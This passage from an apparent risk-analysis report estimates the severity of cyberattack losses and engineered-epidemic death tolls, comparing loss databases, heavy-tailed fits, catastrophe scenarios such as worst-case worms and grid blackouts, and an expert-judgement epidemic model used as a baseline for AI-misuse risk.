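Cyberattacks succeed far more often than chemical or biological attacks, so researchers have thousands of losses to study instead of a handful. Almost all the recorded harm is financial, although some attacks on hospitals may also have caused deaths. Researchers have estimated the yearly worldwide total, the cost of single attacks and the distribution of losses across firms. Estimates of the average or typical loss per event range from about $10,000 to $94 million, depending on which events a dataset includes, and studies disagree on whether the average is finite.

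### The yearly total

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews 27 estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime, ranging from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. Its own estimate is about $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This includes online fraud as well as hacking, partly because criminals use data stolen in breaches to defraud people. The total consists of about $200 billion in losses and repair costs for businesses and public bodies, another $200 billion in losses for individuals, and $100 billion in spending on defense.

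The business figure starts from a British government survey of 2,180 businesses, published in 2025. It found that 43% of them had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, and 16% of that group suffered harm such as stolen money or lost files. Each harmed firm's worst incident cost £8,260 on average. Multiplying these numbers and converting to dollars gives about $726, averaged over all businesses. Lukosiute and colleagues multiply that by three to allow for each firm's other incidents, by 1.4 million businesses, by 1.8 to add the public sector, and by 32 to scale from British to world output. The result is about $176 billion, which they round up.

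The factor of three is a judgment. Firms that noticed any attacks had about 20 a year on average. If only the worst attack did damage, total business losses would be about $59 billion, and if all 20 were equally bad, they would be about $1.2 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues think the total is closer to the low end, because the worst attack probably accounts for much of a firm's yearly loss.

The estimate for individuals starts from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, which covered six crimes, including card fraud and extortion. The average loss was $49 per adult. The calculation adjusts this figure for inflation, divides it by the six crimes' share of all cybercrime against individuals, and scales the result up to the world. The list of inputs gives that share as 14%, but the calculation uses an older figure of 30%. With 14%, individuals' losses would be about $440 billion and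 the grand total about $740 billion, which is still inside the interval.

The $100 billion defense figure is half of what market-research firms say the world spends on cybersecurity. The other half is assumed to go to incident response, which the business figure already includes. Firms pay for defense whether or not an attack succeeds, so this spending counts toward the total cost to society but not toward the severity of an attack.

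The estimate leaves out lost sales, stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations, victims' distress and harm to national security. Lukosiute and colleagues think the harms they could not price may exceed the direct costs.

A yearly total doesn't show how severe individual attacks are. Losses of $400 billion could come from 40 million attacks that cost $10,000 each or from 4,000 that cost $100 million each. The total is also too uncertain to show the effect of AI. A 20% increase would add $100 billion a year, which would be undetectable in an estimate with an interval $900 billion wide.

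### Why the FBI's figure is a floor

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collects complaints from victims of online crime. In 2024 it received nearly 860,000, of which about 256,000 involved losses totaling $16.6 billion. Most complaints come from the United States. According to the head of the complaint center, only 10% to 12% of American victims complained in 2016, and British estimates of reporting rates are similar. The loss total also appears to cover mainly money that went to criminals, not the cost of repairs.

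Lukosiute and colleagues multiply the $16.6 billion by 3.8 to account for world output and by ten to account for unreported crime, which gives about $630 billion. If victims reported 90% of cases, the same method would give $70 billion. The larger figure may be too high because it assumes that unreported losses are as large on average as reported ones, and people who lose more have more reason to report.

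Even the lower bound on losses may be slightly too high, because some victims get money back after they report the crime. In certain cases of business email fraud within the United States, the FBI's recovery team freezes or recovers about 70% of the funds.

### NotPetya and WannaCry

The 2017 cyberattacks WannaCry and NotPetya used worms, malicious programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. WannaCry locked files and demanded a ransom, and NotPetya destroyed data. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, and consider them plausibly the most expensive cyberattacks ever.

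*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) gives the most careful estimate of the losses from NotPetya, with $1.8 billion for the firms the worm hit directly and $7.3 billion for their customers, $9.1 billion in all. The direct figure comes from losses the firms reported. For the customers, the economists used data on which companies supply which others, and compared the profits of the infected firms' customers with those of similar companies whose suppliers escaped.

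As an invented example, suppose profits fell from 5% of assets to 3.8% at the customers and from 5% to 4.8% at the similar companies. The method attributes the extra fall of one percentage point to the worm, which is $10 million for a customer with $1 billion in assets. Comparing the two groups removes the effect of anything that hurt both, such as a weak economy. The estimate can overstate the world's loss if some of the comparison companies gained orders that the customers lost. It can also understate the loss because it misses victims that are not companies, such as Ukrainian government offices.

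Most of the $7.3 billion would fall outside the $500 billion yearly total, which excludes lost revenue. Adding or directly comparing the two kinds of figure therefore mixes different definitions of loss.

Published estimates of losses from the WannaCry worm differ widely. Halstead and Righetti estimate about $1 billion, but their report with Lukosiute cites $10 billion as the high end. Without accounts from the victims, an analyst has to multiply a rough number of infected computers by an assumed cost for each, and if both are three times too high, the total is nine times too high. Companies that sell security products also have a reason to prefer large figures, because large figures attract publicity.

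### Jaguar Land Rover

In August 2025, a cyberattack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped its production lines. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British organization that rates the severity of cyber events, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It also estimated that the attack affected more than 5,000 organizations, including suppliers and dealers, and that the carmaker would bear more than half the cost. The Centre modeled the cost from lost production before the company had fully recovered, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how quickly output returned. The estimate also excludes any later legal costs. The company now faces numerous class-action lawsuits, according to the insurer Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026).

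### Fits to stolen records

Several studies measure a breach by the number of personal records exposed, such as card numbers or medical files, because organizations disclose that number more often than the cost. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) analyzed 956 breaches from 2000 to 2008, mostly in the United States. For breaches of more than about 70,000 records, it found a tail exponent α of 0.7 ± 0.1, so the fitted distribution has an infinite mean. The exponent was similar for businesses, schools, governments and medical institutions.

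Maillart and Sornette explain the exponent by the sizes of organizations. The share of organizations with at least S employees falls roughly as 1/S, and they found that the largest breaches at organizations of size S grow as S^1.3. A breach of V records therefore requires an organization with at least about V^(1/1.3) employees, and the share of organizations that large falls as V^(−0.77), which is close to the fitted 0.7. On this account, the tail is heavy mainly because a few organizations hold the data of very many people.

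Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, repeated the analysis with 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records from 2007 to 2015. The number of such breaches per year was stable, but α fell from 0.57 to 0.37, so the tail became heavier. They also found strong statistical evidence of a maximum breach size, which they estimated at about 224 million records in 2015. With that limit, the average breach size is finite, at about 6 million records.

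In 2017 Yahoo disclosed that a breach in 2013 had exposed all 3 billion of its accounts, 13 times the estimated maximum. The breach happened during the period that Wheatley and colleagues studied but was not yet known. Raising that maximum to 3 billion and leaving α unchanged increases the average from 6 million records to about 32 million.

In *Hype and Heavy Tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) fitted a lognormal curve, which has a finite average, to the sizes of American data breaches. Contrary to Wheatley and colleagues, they found no increase in breach size over a decade. Part of the disagreement may come from the data, because Edwards and colleagues fitted breaches of all sizes in one country, whereas Wheatley and colleagues fitted only large breaches worldwide. Similarly, in Corral's analysis of epidemics, a lognormal curve fits the whole list and a Pareto curve fits the largest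 epidemics.

The number of records in a breach is a poor measure of its cost. Wheatley and colleagues cite an average loss of $213 per stolen record. The Cyentia Institute, a research firm that studies cyber losses, found that the 100 largest incidents of a five-year period exposed 10 billion records and cost $18 billion, or $1.80 per record. If α is the tail exponent for records and the cost of a breach grows only as the number of records to the power c, the tail exponent for cost is α/c. With α = 0.7, the average cost is finite if c is below 0.7, even though the average number of records is infinite.

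### Fits to losses in dollars

Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, used a commercial database from Advisen that lists more than 132,000 cyber events. Only 3,792 of them, about 3%, had a known loss and enough information about the firm. The 668 recorded losses in the information industry have a median of about $38,000 and a mean of $12 million. The largest, $5 billion, makes up 62% of their total.

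This loss probably did not come from an attack. The statistics by event type list it under unauthorized data collection, and the amount matches the penalty that the US Federal Trade Commission imposed on Facebook in 2019 for privacy violations. An estimate of attack severity based on this database, without checking its entries, would include a fine for a company's own conduct.

The estimated exponent also depends heavily on the threshold where the Pareto curve starts. One of Peters and colleagues' fits for the information industry starts the curve at the smallest recorded loss, $1, and gives α = 0.09. That curve implies that one loss in 12 exceeds $1 trillion, so the exponent is a poor measure of real losses. Their estimates based only on the largest losses are more informative.

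Peters and colleagues doubt many recorded losses of $1 billion or more, because these are often rounded, combine many kinds of cost, and may include awards that nobody will pay in full. They therefore re-estimated the tail without the largest losses, using a formula that accounts for the missing events. If the losses followed a single Pareto distribution, removing the top few would leave the exponent α roughly unchanged. In finance and administrative services, α instead rose above 1, which makes the average loss finite. In information, professional services and public administration, the tail stayed heavy and the estimates changed with the cutoffs.

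For a company with $1 billion that wants to insure a tenth of it, removing the doubtful losses lowered the highest premium it should accept by up to 86% in finance and up to 99.6% in public administration.

*Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) notes that insurers lacked a proven way to judge whether heavy-tailed cyber risks are suitable for pooling. Peters and colleagues simulated an insurer covering five industries. Its extreme yearly losses were 27% to 42% higher than the average of the separate industries' extremes, although spreading the risk should have lowered them. The excess is about one to two standard errors, so the evidence that pooling fails is weak.

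| Study | What it measures | Curve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | Records per breach | Pareto, α = 0.7 | Infinite |
| Wheatley and colleagues | Records per breach | Pareto with a maximum, α = 0.37 in 2015 | Finite, but set by the maximum |
| Edwards and colleagues | Records per breach | Lognormal | Finite |
| Peters and colleagues, largest losses removed | Dollars per event | Pareto tail, five industries | Finite in two, unclear or infinite in three |

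The loss from an attack on a firm is limited to what the firm and its insurers, customers and suppliers can lose, so the true average loss is finite. The disagreement is about whether past losses are enough to estimate it. The Yahoo case suggests that they were not enough for breaches measured by the number of records exposed.

### Which losses get recorded

The loss per event depends mostly on how an event gets into the record.

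| Record | Events covered | Loss per event |
|---|---|---|
| British survey, in Lukosiute and colleagues | Worst incident of the year at harmed businesses | Mean about $10,600 |
| FBI complaints, in Lukosiute and colleagues | Complaints with a loss, 2024 | Mean about $65,000 |
| Advisen, in Peters and colleagues | 768 malicious data breaches | Median $0.5 million, mean $21 million |
| Chubb claims, in Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) | US firms with revenue of $1 billion or more, 2025 | Mean about $4.4 million |
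| Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) | Extreme events mentioned in filings to the US securities regulator, 2015–2019 | Median $94 million |

Databases built from news reports, lawsuits and regulators' files overrepresent expensive events. This bias can change the estimated tail as well as the average. For example, if true losses follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.2, their average is finite. But if the chance that an event enters the database doubles with every tenfold increase in its cost, the recorded losses follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.9 and appear to have an infinite average.

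Small events are certainly missing from the data. Maillart and Sornette point out that criminals had infected millions of home computers, each a possible small theft of data, but almost none of these thefts appear in the dataset they used. Starting the fit at a high threshold avoids this problem only if reporting is equally complete at every size above it. Wheatley and colleagues also had no size for almost 40% of their events. Leaving these out does no harm if they were mostly small, but if many were large, the study underestimates how often large breaches occur.

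Extrapolating from a selected set of incidents can give very misleading loss figures. According to Lukosiute and colleagues, a model from the RAND Corporation, a research organization, applied the share of revenue lost in about 900 recorded incidents to whole sectors of the economy. This gave losses of $22.5 trillion a year, about 22% of world output. They treat this figure as a theoretical maximum, not an estimate of real losses.

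Firm size biases surveys in the opposite direction. The British survey had cost data from fewer than 80 firms with 250 or more employees, so it may not include any of the largest firms. Under Maillart and Sornette's S^1.3 relationship, where S is firm size, a firm ten times as large has a worst breach about 20 times as large. Wheatley and colleagues measured size by stock-market value and found a weaker effect, with a firm ten times as large having roughly four times as many breaches and four times the severity.

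Losses at big firms also seem to be rising faster. Chubb's average claim from its large American clients doubled from $2.2 million in 2024 to $4.4 million in 2025, while claims from small firms were stable. Chubb attributes the increase to interrupted business and lawsuits over privacy and stolen data. These figures cover only what one insurer's clients claimed, not their whole losses. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports an analysis by the security company Dataminr that found a heavier tail in 2025, with clusters of losses at $100 million and above $1 billion. Rounding would also produce such clusters, so they are weak evidence of a real change.

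### Large attacks and the yearly total

Cybercrime losses are far less concentrated in the largest events than they would be under a Pareto curve with α = 0.7, where the largest event would account for about 30% of the total on average. The 100 largest incidents in the Cyentia Institute's five-year record cost about $3.6 billion a year, less than 2% of the $200 billion that Lukosiute and colleagues estimate for businesses and public bodies. NotPetya cost about 2% of one year's total for all cybercrime. The periods and definitions differ, but not by enough to explain the gap.

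Much of the total comes from fraud against individuals, who can lose no more than their savings and what they can borrow. This supports Anterola and colleagues' finding that frequent small crimes cause most of the financial harm, although their model assumes the same $500 billion total and so is not independent evidence.

Rare disasters could still cause larger losses than the record suggests. Halstead and Righetti think that worse versions of the two worms could plausibly have caused around $100 billion in damage. One such attack every ten years would add $10 billion a year, or 2% of the present annual total. An attack of that size would have to succeed about five times a year to match that total.

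## Scenario estimates of cyber catastrophes

No known cyberattack has cost much more than $10 billion, so Halstead and Righetti's figure of around $100 billion for a worse version of the 2017 worms can't come from records. To estimate the cost of a larger attack, researchers describe one in detail and calculate its consequences. Eling explains in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, an article on the American Academy of Actuaries' website, that past losses are a poor guide because attackers' methods change quickly, victims have reasons to hide incidents, and data on very large events are sparse.

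### Building a scenario

Researchers first specify which systems an attack disables. They then estimate how much output the systems' owners lose each day, how long the outage lasts, how fast output recovers, and how much the businesses that depend on those systems lose.

Eling and two colleagues model how disruption spreads to other businesses using a method from disaster economics, the dynamic inoperability input-output model. Inoperability is the share of its normal output that a sector can't deliver. The model links sectors by how much they depend on each other, so a failure in telecommunications also reduces output in retail, banking and health care. Each sector then recovers at its own rate.

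Suppose an attack cuts 40% of the output of a telecommunications industry that normally produces $2 billion a day, and that the industry closes a tenth of the remaining gap each day. Its total loss is 0.4/0.1, or four days of normal output, which is $8 billion. Suppose also that retailers produce $5 billion a day and lose 1% of their output for every 10% that telecommunications loses. They lose 0.4 days of output, or $2 billion, for a total of $10 billion. If the industry closes only a twentieth of the gap each day, the total doubles to $20 billion, although the attack is the same. (The figures are invented.)

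Eling's estimates for an attack on American hospitals also depend on how quickly the hospitals recover and how much of their work stops. They range from $6.2 billion to $62.1 billion.

### Worse versions of the 2017 worms

Halstead and Righetti estimate what WannaCry and NotPetya could have cost in 2017 if nothing had limited them. WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours before a researcher activated a kill switch in its code that stopped most of the damage. NotPetya targeted Ukraine, where about 75% of its infections occurred.

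In one of their three extrapolations, WannaCry keeps spreading. They assume that infections double every 1.2 hours, as they did before the kill switch was activated, and that each infected computer costs about $8,700, which puts the real attack at $2 billion. Two more hours of spread bring the loss to $6 billion, six hours to $66 billion and eight hours to $210 billion. After 13 hours the loss is $3.9 trillion and the worm has infected 444 million computers, slightly more than the roughly 400 million running vulnerable versions of Windows. The result depends mostly on when the doubling stops. It is also proportional to the assumed cost of the real attack, so using the $8 billion that Eling cites for WannaCry would make every loss estimate four times as large.

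Another extrapolation applies Ukraine's proportional loss from NotPetya to the whole world. Ukraine's finance minister said the attack cost the country 0.5% of its annual output, and the same share of world output in 2017 was $408 billion. In the article that quoted the minister, the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary". The minister's figure could also be too low, because when Halstead and Righetti use it to estimate NotPetya's actual worldwide cost, they get $2.6 billion, about a quarter of their preferred estimate.

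The remaining method uses a Ukrainian official's claim that NotPetya destroyed 5% of the country's computers. Halstead and Righetti apply that share to the world's 2 billion computers, assume that each costs $500 to replace, and report a total of $25 billion, though these inputs give $50 billion. Both figures understate the total loss because they leave out lost business.

Halstead and Righetti consider the highest results implausible. They judge losses above $200 billion less plausible because companies would disconnect and repair their computers as the worm spread, and the spread would slow anyway as the worm ran out of new computers to infect. They judge losses above $100 billion less plausible because damage grows more slowly than infections, since a company that shuts down when 10% of its computers fail loses little more when the rest fail. They present both as rough judgments.

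They also compare their results with scenarios that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published in 2019 for a similar worm. Lloyd's sorted the world's companies by size and sector and gave each group a chance of infection based on its past record and its defenses. In the mildest version, the worm infects 250,000 companies and encrypts about 30 million computers, or 1.5% of the world's total. The loss is $85 billion, made up of $50 billion in lost productivity and consumption, $8 billion in cleanup costs, $1 billion in ransoms and $26 billion in losses at businesses that the worm did not infect. In the worst version, the worm also destroys backup files, and the loss is $193 billion.

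The mildest version of the Lloyd's scenario implies a cost of about $2,800 per infected computer. At that rate, eight extra hours of WannaCry would have cost about $67 billion instead of $210 billion. Halstead and Righetti could not find out how Lloyd's estimated the length of the business interruptions, so the Lloyd's estimates only modestly support their own figures, despite the agreement between them. Lloyd's also assumed that a worm could reach at most about 40% of a company's computers, but NotPetya infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank.

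Tens of millions of infections would have a precedent, since an earlier worm, ILOVEYOU, infected 50 million computers within ten days. Damage estimates from that period are of little help because they vary so widely. At a congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for another worm, SoBig, ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

The $100 billion estimate applies to 2017. Halstead and Righetti warn that security has improved since then, and that a worm would now need to be more complex to do the same damage. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and newer security software can detect unusual behavior as well as known malicious code. They therefore use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion for an attack today, with the worst cases of 2017 near the upper end. They add that, without access to classified information about the best attackers, it is hard to judge how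 well current defenses would work.

### A week without electricity

The worm estimates start with an attack and calculate the loss. Matthew van der Merwe's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026), also published by GovAI, instead starts with a loss of $100 billion and estimates that a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week would cause it.

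A $100 billion loss from a week-long blackout affecting 100 million people works out to about $143 per person per day. The largest blackout in North American history offers a rough check. According to *The 2003 Northeast Blackout* (2008), 50 million people lost power for up to two days, at least 11 died, and the cost was about $6 billion. That is at least $60 per person per day, or roughly $105 at today's prices. At that rate, a week without power for 100 million people would cost at least $74 billion, which is reasonably close to $100 billion. The daily cost probably rises during a long blackout, as backup generators run out of fuel.

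The study puts this blackout four orders of magnitude above any recorded cyberattack on a power grid. One of the largest, in Ukraine in December 2015, cut power to 225,000 customers for several hours, according to Hunton's *NERC report highlights lessons learned from Ukraine electric utility cyber attack*. If "several hours" means six and each customer represents 2.5 people, the blackout in van der Merwe's scenario affects about 180 times as many people and lasts 28 times as long, which makes it about 5,000 times larger in person-hours without power.

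Other recorded attacks do not change the comparison much. A 2016 attack cut power to one-fifth of Kyiv's residents, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Ukraine blackouts caused by malware attacks warn against evolving cybersecurity threats* (2024). Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026) reported that the United States turned off lights in Venezuela by hacking the grid in January 2026, but van der Merwe published his comparison six months after that attack. McDonnell (2026) wrote in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* that the United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its own grid, although a senior energy official told him the threat was growing.

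Van der Merwe considered two ways an attack could cause such a blackout: damaging critical equipment, or setting off cascading failures and preventing the power from being restored. He found no single technical obstacle whose removal would make either one easy. The main limit is organizational, because attackers would have to coordinate many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets. The 2003 blackout supports the idea that prolonging a blackout is harder than starting one. Human error and equipment failures blacked out eight states and part of Canada within hours, but power was back within two days.

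He concludes that a $100 billion grid attack is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed for that scenario. An AI system that let unskilled attackers carry it out would probably create more serious dangers in other areas first. The most capable states may already be able to do it, and fear of retaliation seems to deter them outside active conflict. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* makes a similar assumption about states. In its scenario for a large grid attack, the attackers cut off about a million customers and limit the damage to avoid provoking certain retaliation.

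Van der Merwe thinks a $10 billion attack, about the cost of the 2003 blackout at today's prices, is much easier and may be a better threshold for safeguards. Johansmeyer (2025) is more skeptical about large attacks in general, arguing in *Lights Out* that they are extremely difficult to carry out and that fears about their effects may exceed the real risk.

An older estimate from Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge gives much higher losses for a shorter blackout. In *Business Blackout* (2015), attackers damage power stations in the northeastern United States. Fortune (2015) describes a version in which 50 of almost 700 generators fail, the blackout lasts about four days, and the economy loses $243 billion. *Lloyd's Business Blackout* (Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, 2015) describes a worse version in which twice as many generators fail and the loss reaches $1 trillion, of which insurers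 would pay $71.1 billion. Lloyd's and Cambridge call the attack improbable but technically possible.

Even if 100 million people had no power for all four days, the cost per person of the 2003 blackout would imply a loss of about $42 billion at today's prices, a sixth of Lloyd's $243 billion. The Cambridge researchers estimated the direct losses and then used a macroeconomic model, which may explain part of the difference because it can include losses that continue after the power returns. Van der Merwe's threshold of 100 million people without power for a week therefore depends on how he counts losses. Under the Lloyd's method, a much smaller blackout would cost $100 billion.

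### Failures across the economy

Cyber scenarios from different organizations are hard to compare because the organizations use different methods and count different losses. To allow a comparison, Eling and his colleagues ran six widely discussed scenarios through the same model, for the United States only.

| Scenario | Estimated US loss |
|---|---|
| Outage at a major cloud provider | $0.54 billion to $1.26 billion |
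| Failure of major internet networks | $1.5 billion |
| Extortion of operators of industrial control systems | $11.6 billion to $34.8 billion |
| Shutdown of city government services | $23.3 billion |
| Attack on several critical sectors at once | $24.2 billion to $47.1 billion |
| Attack on hospitals and the health sector | $6.2 billion to $62.1 billion |

The cloud outage costs the least because the model assumes a fairly quick recovery. Even the largest loss, about $62 billion, is 0.3% of US output and half the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which Eling puts at around $125 billion. He concludes that insurers could cover events of this size. The model's ranges reflect only uncertainty about the assumptions that the researchers varied, so the single figure for the network failure, $1.5 billion, is not necessarily more certain than the hospital figures.

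Lloyd's and the Cambridge researchers estimated far larger losses from an attack on a major financial payments system. Their estimate of $3.5 trillion worldwide over five years is a weighted average of three levels of severity. Losses at those levels range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The average is about 3.5% of one year's world output, more than ten times the share of US output in Eling's worst case. However, the two estimates need adjustment before they can be compared directly, because the payments scenario counts five years of lost growth in 107 countries, while Eling's model follows a disruption until the affected sectors recover.

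If the average is $3.5 trillion, the $16 trillion version can have a weight of at most about 9%. At that weight, it would supply 43% of the average, so a small change in the weight would change the average considerably.

### Size and probability

The table compares the scenarios with NotPetya, whose actual cost was about $10 billion.

| Scenario | Estimated loss | Multiple of NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
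| Six US scenarios, Eling | $0.54 billion to $62.1 billion | 0.05 to 6 |
| Worst-case 2017 worms, Halstead and Righetti | About $100 billion | 10 |
| Week-long US blackout, GovAI | $100 billion | 10 |
| Worldwide worm, Lloyd's (2019) | $85 billion to $193 billion | 9 to 19 |
| Northeastern US blackout, Lloyd's (2015) | $243 billion to $1 trillion | 24 to 100 |
| Payments attack over five years, Lloyd's | $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion | 220 to 1,600 |

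Each scenario assumes that the attack succeeds and estimates the resulting loss, so these multiples are not evidence of how often such attacks would happen. The range between the mild and extreme versions is a severity distribution only if someone assigns a probability to each version.

By contrast, engineers have a long record of ordinary blackouts. IEEE Spectrum's *Blackout Threat Unmitigated a Decade After the Northeast Went Dark* (2013) reports a calculation that a blackout three times the size of the one in 2003, interrupting about a quarter of the electrical service in the continental United States, has a 1% chance of happening in any year. That is close to the share of Americans who lose power in van der Merwe's scenario, but the 1% is based on past failures, none of which was a deliberate attempt to keep the power off for a week.

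The record of destructive worms is much too short to give a reliable estimate of how often a catastrophic one would occur. Halstead and Righetti count two data-destroying worms since 2009 that cost at least $1 billion, which gives a chance of about 13% a year. Fitting a Pareto curve to those two losses, of $1 billion and $10 billion, gives a tail exponent of 0.87 and implies a $100 billion worm about once in 420 years. But the exponent has a standard error of 0.6. Moving it by one standard error in either direction changes the estimate to once in 25 years or once in 7,000 years, so the expected harm from such worms could be $4 billion a year or $14 million a year.

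The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports that the researchers put the probability of Lloyd's payments scenario at roughly 3.3%, or once in 30 years, and did not consider the attack likely. If that is a yearly chance, the attack is more likely than not to happen within 30 years, and its expected harm is about $117 billion a year. That is nearly a quarter of the $500 billion that Lukosiute and colleagues estimate for all cybercrime. If the rate were once in 300 years, the expected harm would be about $12 billion a year. Thirty years without such an attack would be unsurprising at either rate.

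## Risk models built on expert judgement

Published models of AI-enabled attacks usually start from a baseline, the risk if attackers had no help from AI, and then estimate how AI changes that risk. The baseline needs a figure for the harm done by one successful attack. Where no such attack has happened, researchers choose that figure by combining records of similar events with their own judgement and that of experts.

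### The death toll in the epidemic model

Righetti's model of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or very small group multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with the education and money to try
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who could carry out the rest of the plan before anyone stopped them
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a released virus "takes off"
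- the number of deaths if it does

The first five give a chance of about 0.15% a year (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%), or once in about 670 years.

A release counts as taking off if it kills at least 10,000 people. The estimated chance of this is 20%, rounded up generously from 16%, which is the product of three judgements: a 40% chance that any known virus design could start an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker would pick one that could, and an 80% chance that it would then spread.

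Because of the threshold, smaller outbreaks count as failures with no deaths, but this barely affects the total. Even if the four in five releases that count as failures each killed 1,000 people, the average would rise only from 500,000 deaths per release to 500,800.

Righetti estimates deaths after take-off from three studies of natural pandemics. He draws on Marani and colleagues for an average of 2.2 million deaths a year and on Glennerster and colleagues for 1.5 million. The third study, a 2016 paper by Fan and colleagues on twentieth-century influenza pandemics, gives about 20 million deaths per pandemic.

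To convert the two yearly figures into totals, Righetti assumes that a pandemic lasts one to three years and multiplies by two, which gives 4.4 million and 3 million deaths. Multiplying by one or three would make the first total 2.2 million or 6.6 million. He justifies the adjustment with COVID-19, which had 2.5 million recorded deaths in its first 72 weeks but caused about 20 million excess deaths over three years. Doubling a yearly rate would not account for that difference, since 2.5 million deaths in 72 weeks works out to only about 3.6 million over two years. Part of the remaining difference comes from deaths that official counts missed.

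Without the influenza study, most of the averages Righetti compares are between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers these averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million, so more than half of the average toll seems to come from epidemics larger than almost any on record.

He estimates 2.5 million deaths, with a 90% range of 0.1 million to 10 million. He links the low end to Ebola and the high end to outbreaks slightly smaller than COVID-19. The largest Ebola epidemic killed about 11,000 people, so his low end is about nine times that number. He suggests that few epidemics would be mild because an attacker is trying to cause harm, but he also mentions that attackers might choose whichever virus is easiest to make.

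### A deadlier typical epidemic

Righetti fits a lognormal distribution to this range. Its median is the square root of the product of the range's two ends, or 1 million deaths, and its mean is about 2.7 million, close to his figure of 2.5 million. The worst 5% of epidemics account for about 40% of that mean. Epidemics that kill more than 100 million people account for only 3% of it, but for most of the average in the historical studies.

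The table compares his curve with the earlier illustrative Pareto curve for attacks that kill at least 10,000 people, which has α = 0.71 and a cap of 8 billion deaths.

| | Righetti's lognormal | Pareto illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Median deaths | 1 million | 26,500 |
| Mean deaths | 2.7 million | 1.24 million |
| Chance of at least 100,000 deaths | 95% | 19% |
| Chance of at least 10 million | 5% | 0.7% |
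| Chance of at least 100 million | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 720 |

The means differ by a factor of about two, but the medians by a factor of nearly 40. Righetti's typical epidemic is far deadlier than the illustration's, and his worst cases are rarer. The illustration shows that a plausible mean can come from two very different assumptions about what an attack would do, though it is not a competing forecast.

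Righetti warned about this problem in his instructions to the reviewers of his model, using an invented case with a 50% chance of 10,000 deaths, a 40% chance of 100,000 and a 10% chance of 10 million. The average is about 1.05 million deaths (the instructions say 1.4 million), and 96% of it comes from the 10% chance. A lognormal curve with a range of 100,000 to 1 million deaths misses that chance and gives an average of 0.4 million. A curve with a range of 100,000 to 10 million gives 2.7 million, which he calls too big for this case, and cutting that curve off at 10 million lowers the average to 1.7 million. His own model uses the same range without a cutoff, so capping it at 10 million deaths would reduce his severity figure by about a third.

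### Median and average deaths per year

Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths a year, but Righetti's headline figure is about 2,000 "expected deaths" a year. According to the captions and results section, that figure is a median. It is the middle result of 100,000 simulation runs, each of which drew a random value for each quantity from its range and multiplied the values together.

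The figure of 3,750 combines a median probability with an average death toll, so it is neither the median nor the average of the simulation. Using medians for both gives 0.15% of 1 million, or 1,500 deaths, which is close to the headline. If the yearly probability roughly follows a lognormal curve, its average is about 0.35%, and using averages for both gives close to 9,000 deaths a year. Fitting a lognormal directly to the reported range of yearly deaths, 146 to 35,000, also gives an average of about 9,000.

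Expected harm is an average, so the baseline implied by Righetti's inputs is more than four times his headline figure, which is a median. The median fairly summarises what he considers a typical answer, but it should not be compared with the cost of a safeguard or with deaths from other causes.

The range of 0.1 million to 10 million deaths is also ambiguous. The main tables present it as the possible deaths if a release starts an epidemic, while an appendix labels it "average epidemic severity". If the range covers individual epidemics, about one in 20 kills more than 10 million people. If it expresses uncertainty about the average, individual epidemics could exceed 10 million deaths much more often.

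### The baseline under other death tolls

The next table keeps the probability at 0.15% and changes only the average toll.

| Basis for the death toll | Average deaths per epidemic | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's estimate | 2.5 million | 3,750 |
| Historical studies without epidemics above 100 million deaths | 0.4 million to 1.1 million | 600 to 1,650 |
| Twentieth-century influenza pandemics | 20 million | 30,000 |

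The highest figure is 50 times the lowest, so uncertainty about severity matters almost as much as uncertainty about probability, which spans a factor of 70. Using the average probability instead of the median would multiply every row by about 2.3.

Neither alternative is clearly better than Righetti's estimate. The influenza figure comes from a few pandemics, and the one in 1918 dominates the average. Leaving out epidemics above 100 million deaths sets an upper limit, and the historical record isn't enough to justify that limit. An appendix to Righetti's report cites Marani and colleagues for an average of about 300,000 deaths per epidemic, which would lower the yearly figure to 450.

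The model also uses the same death toll for every kind of attacker. One reviewer expected people with doctorates in molecular biology to be able to cause 100 to 1,000 times more harm than people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. Righetti agrees that later work could separate the groups. Separating them would make little difference in the baseline, because people with laboratory doctorates account for about 70% of the attacks he expects. If everyone else's attacks killed a hundredth as many people, the average toll would fall by only about 30%. It would fall much further if most attackers had less training.

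### How forecasters judge extreme death tolls

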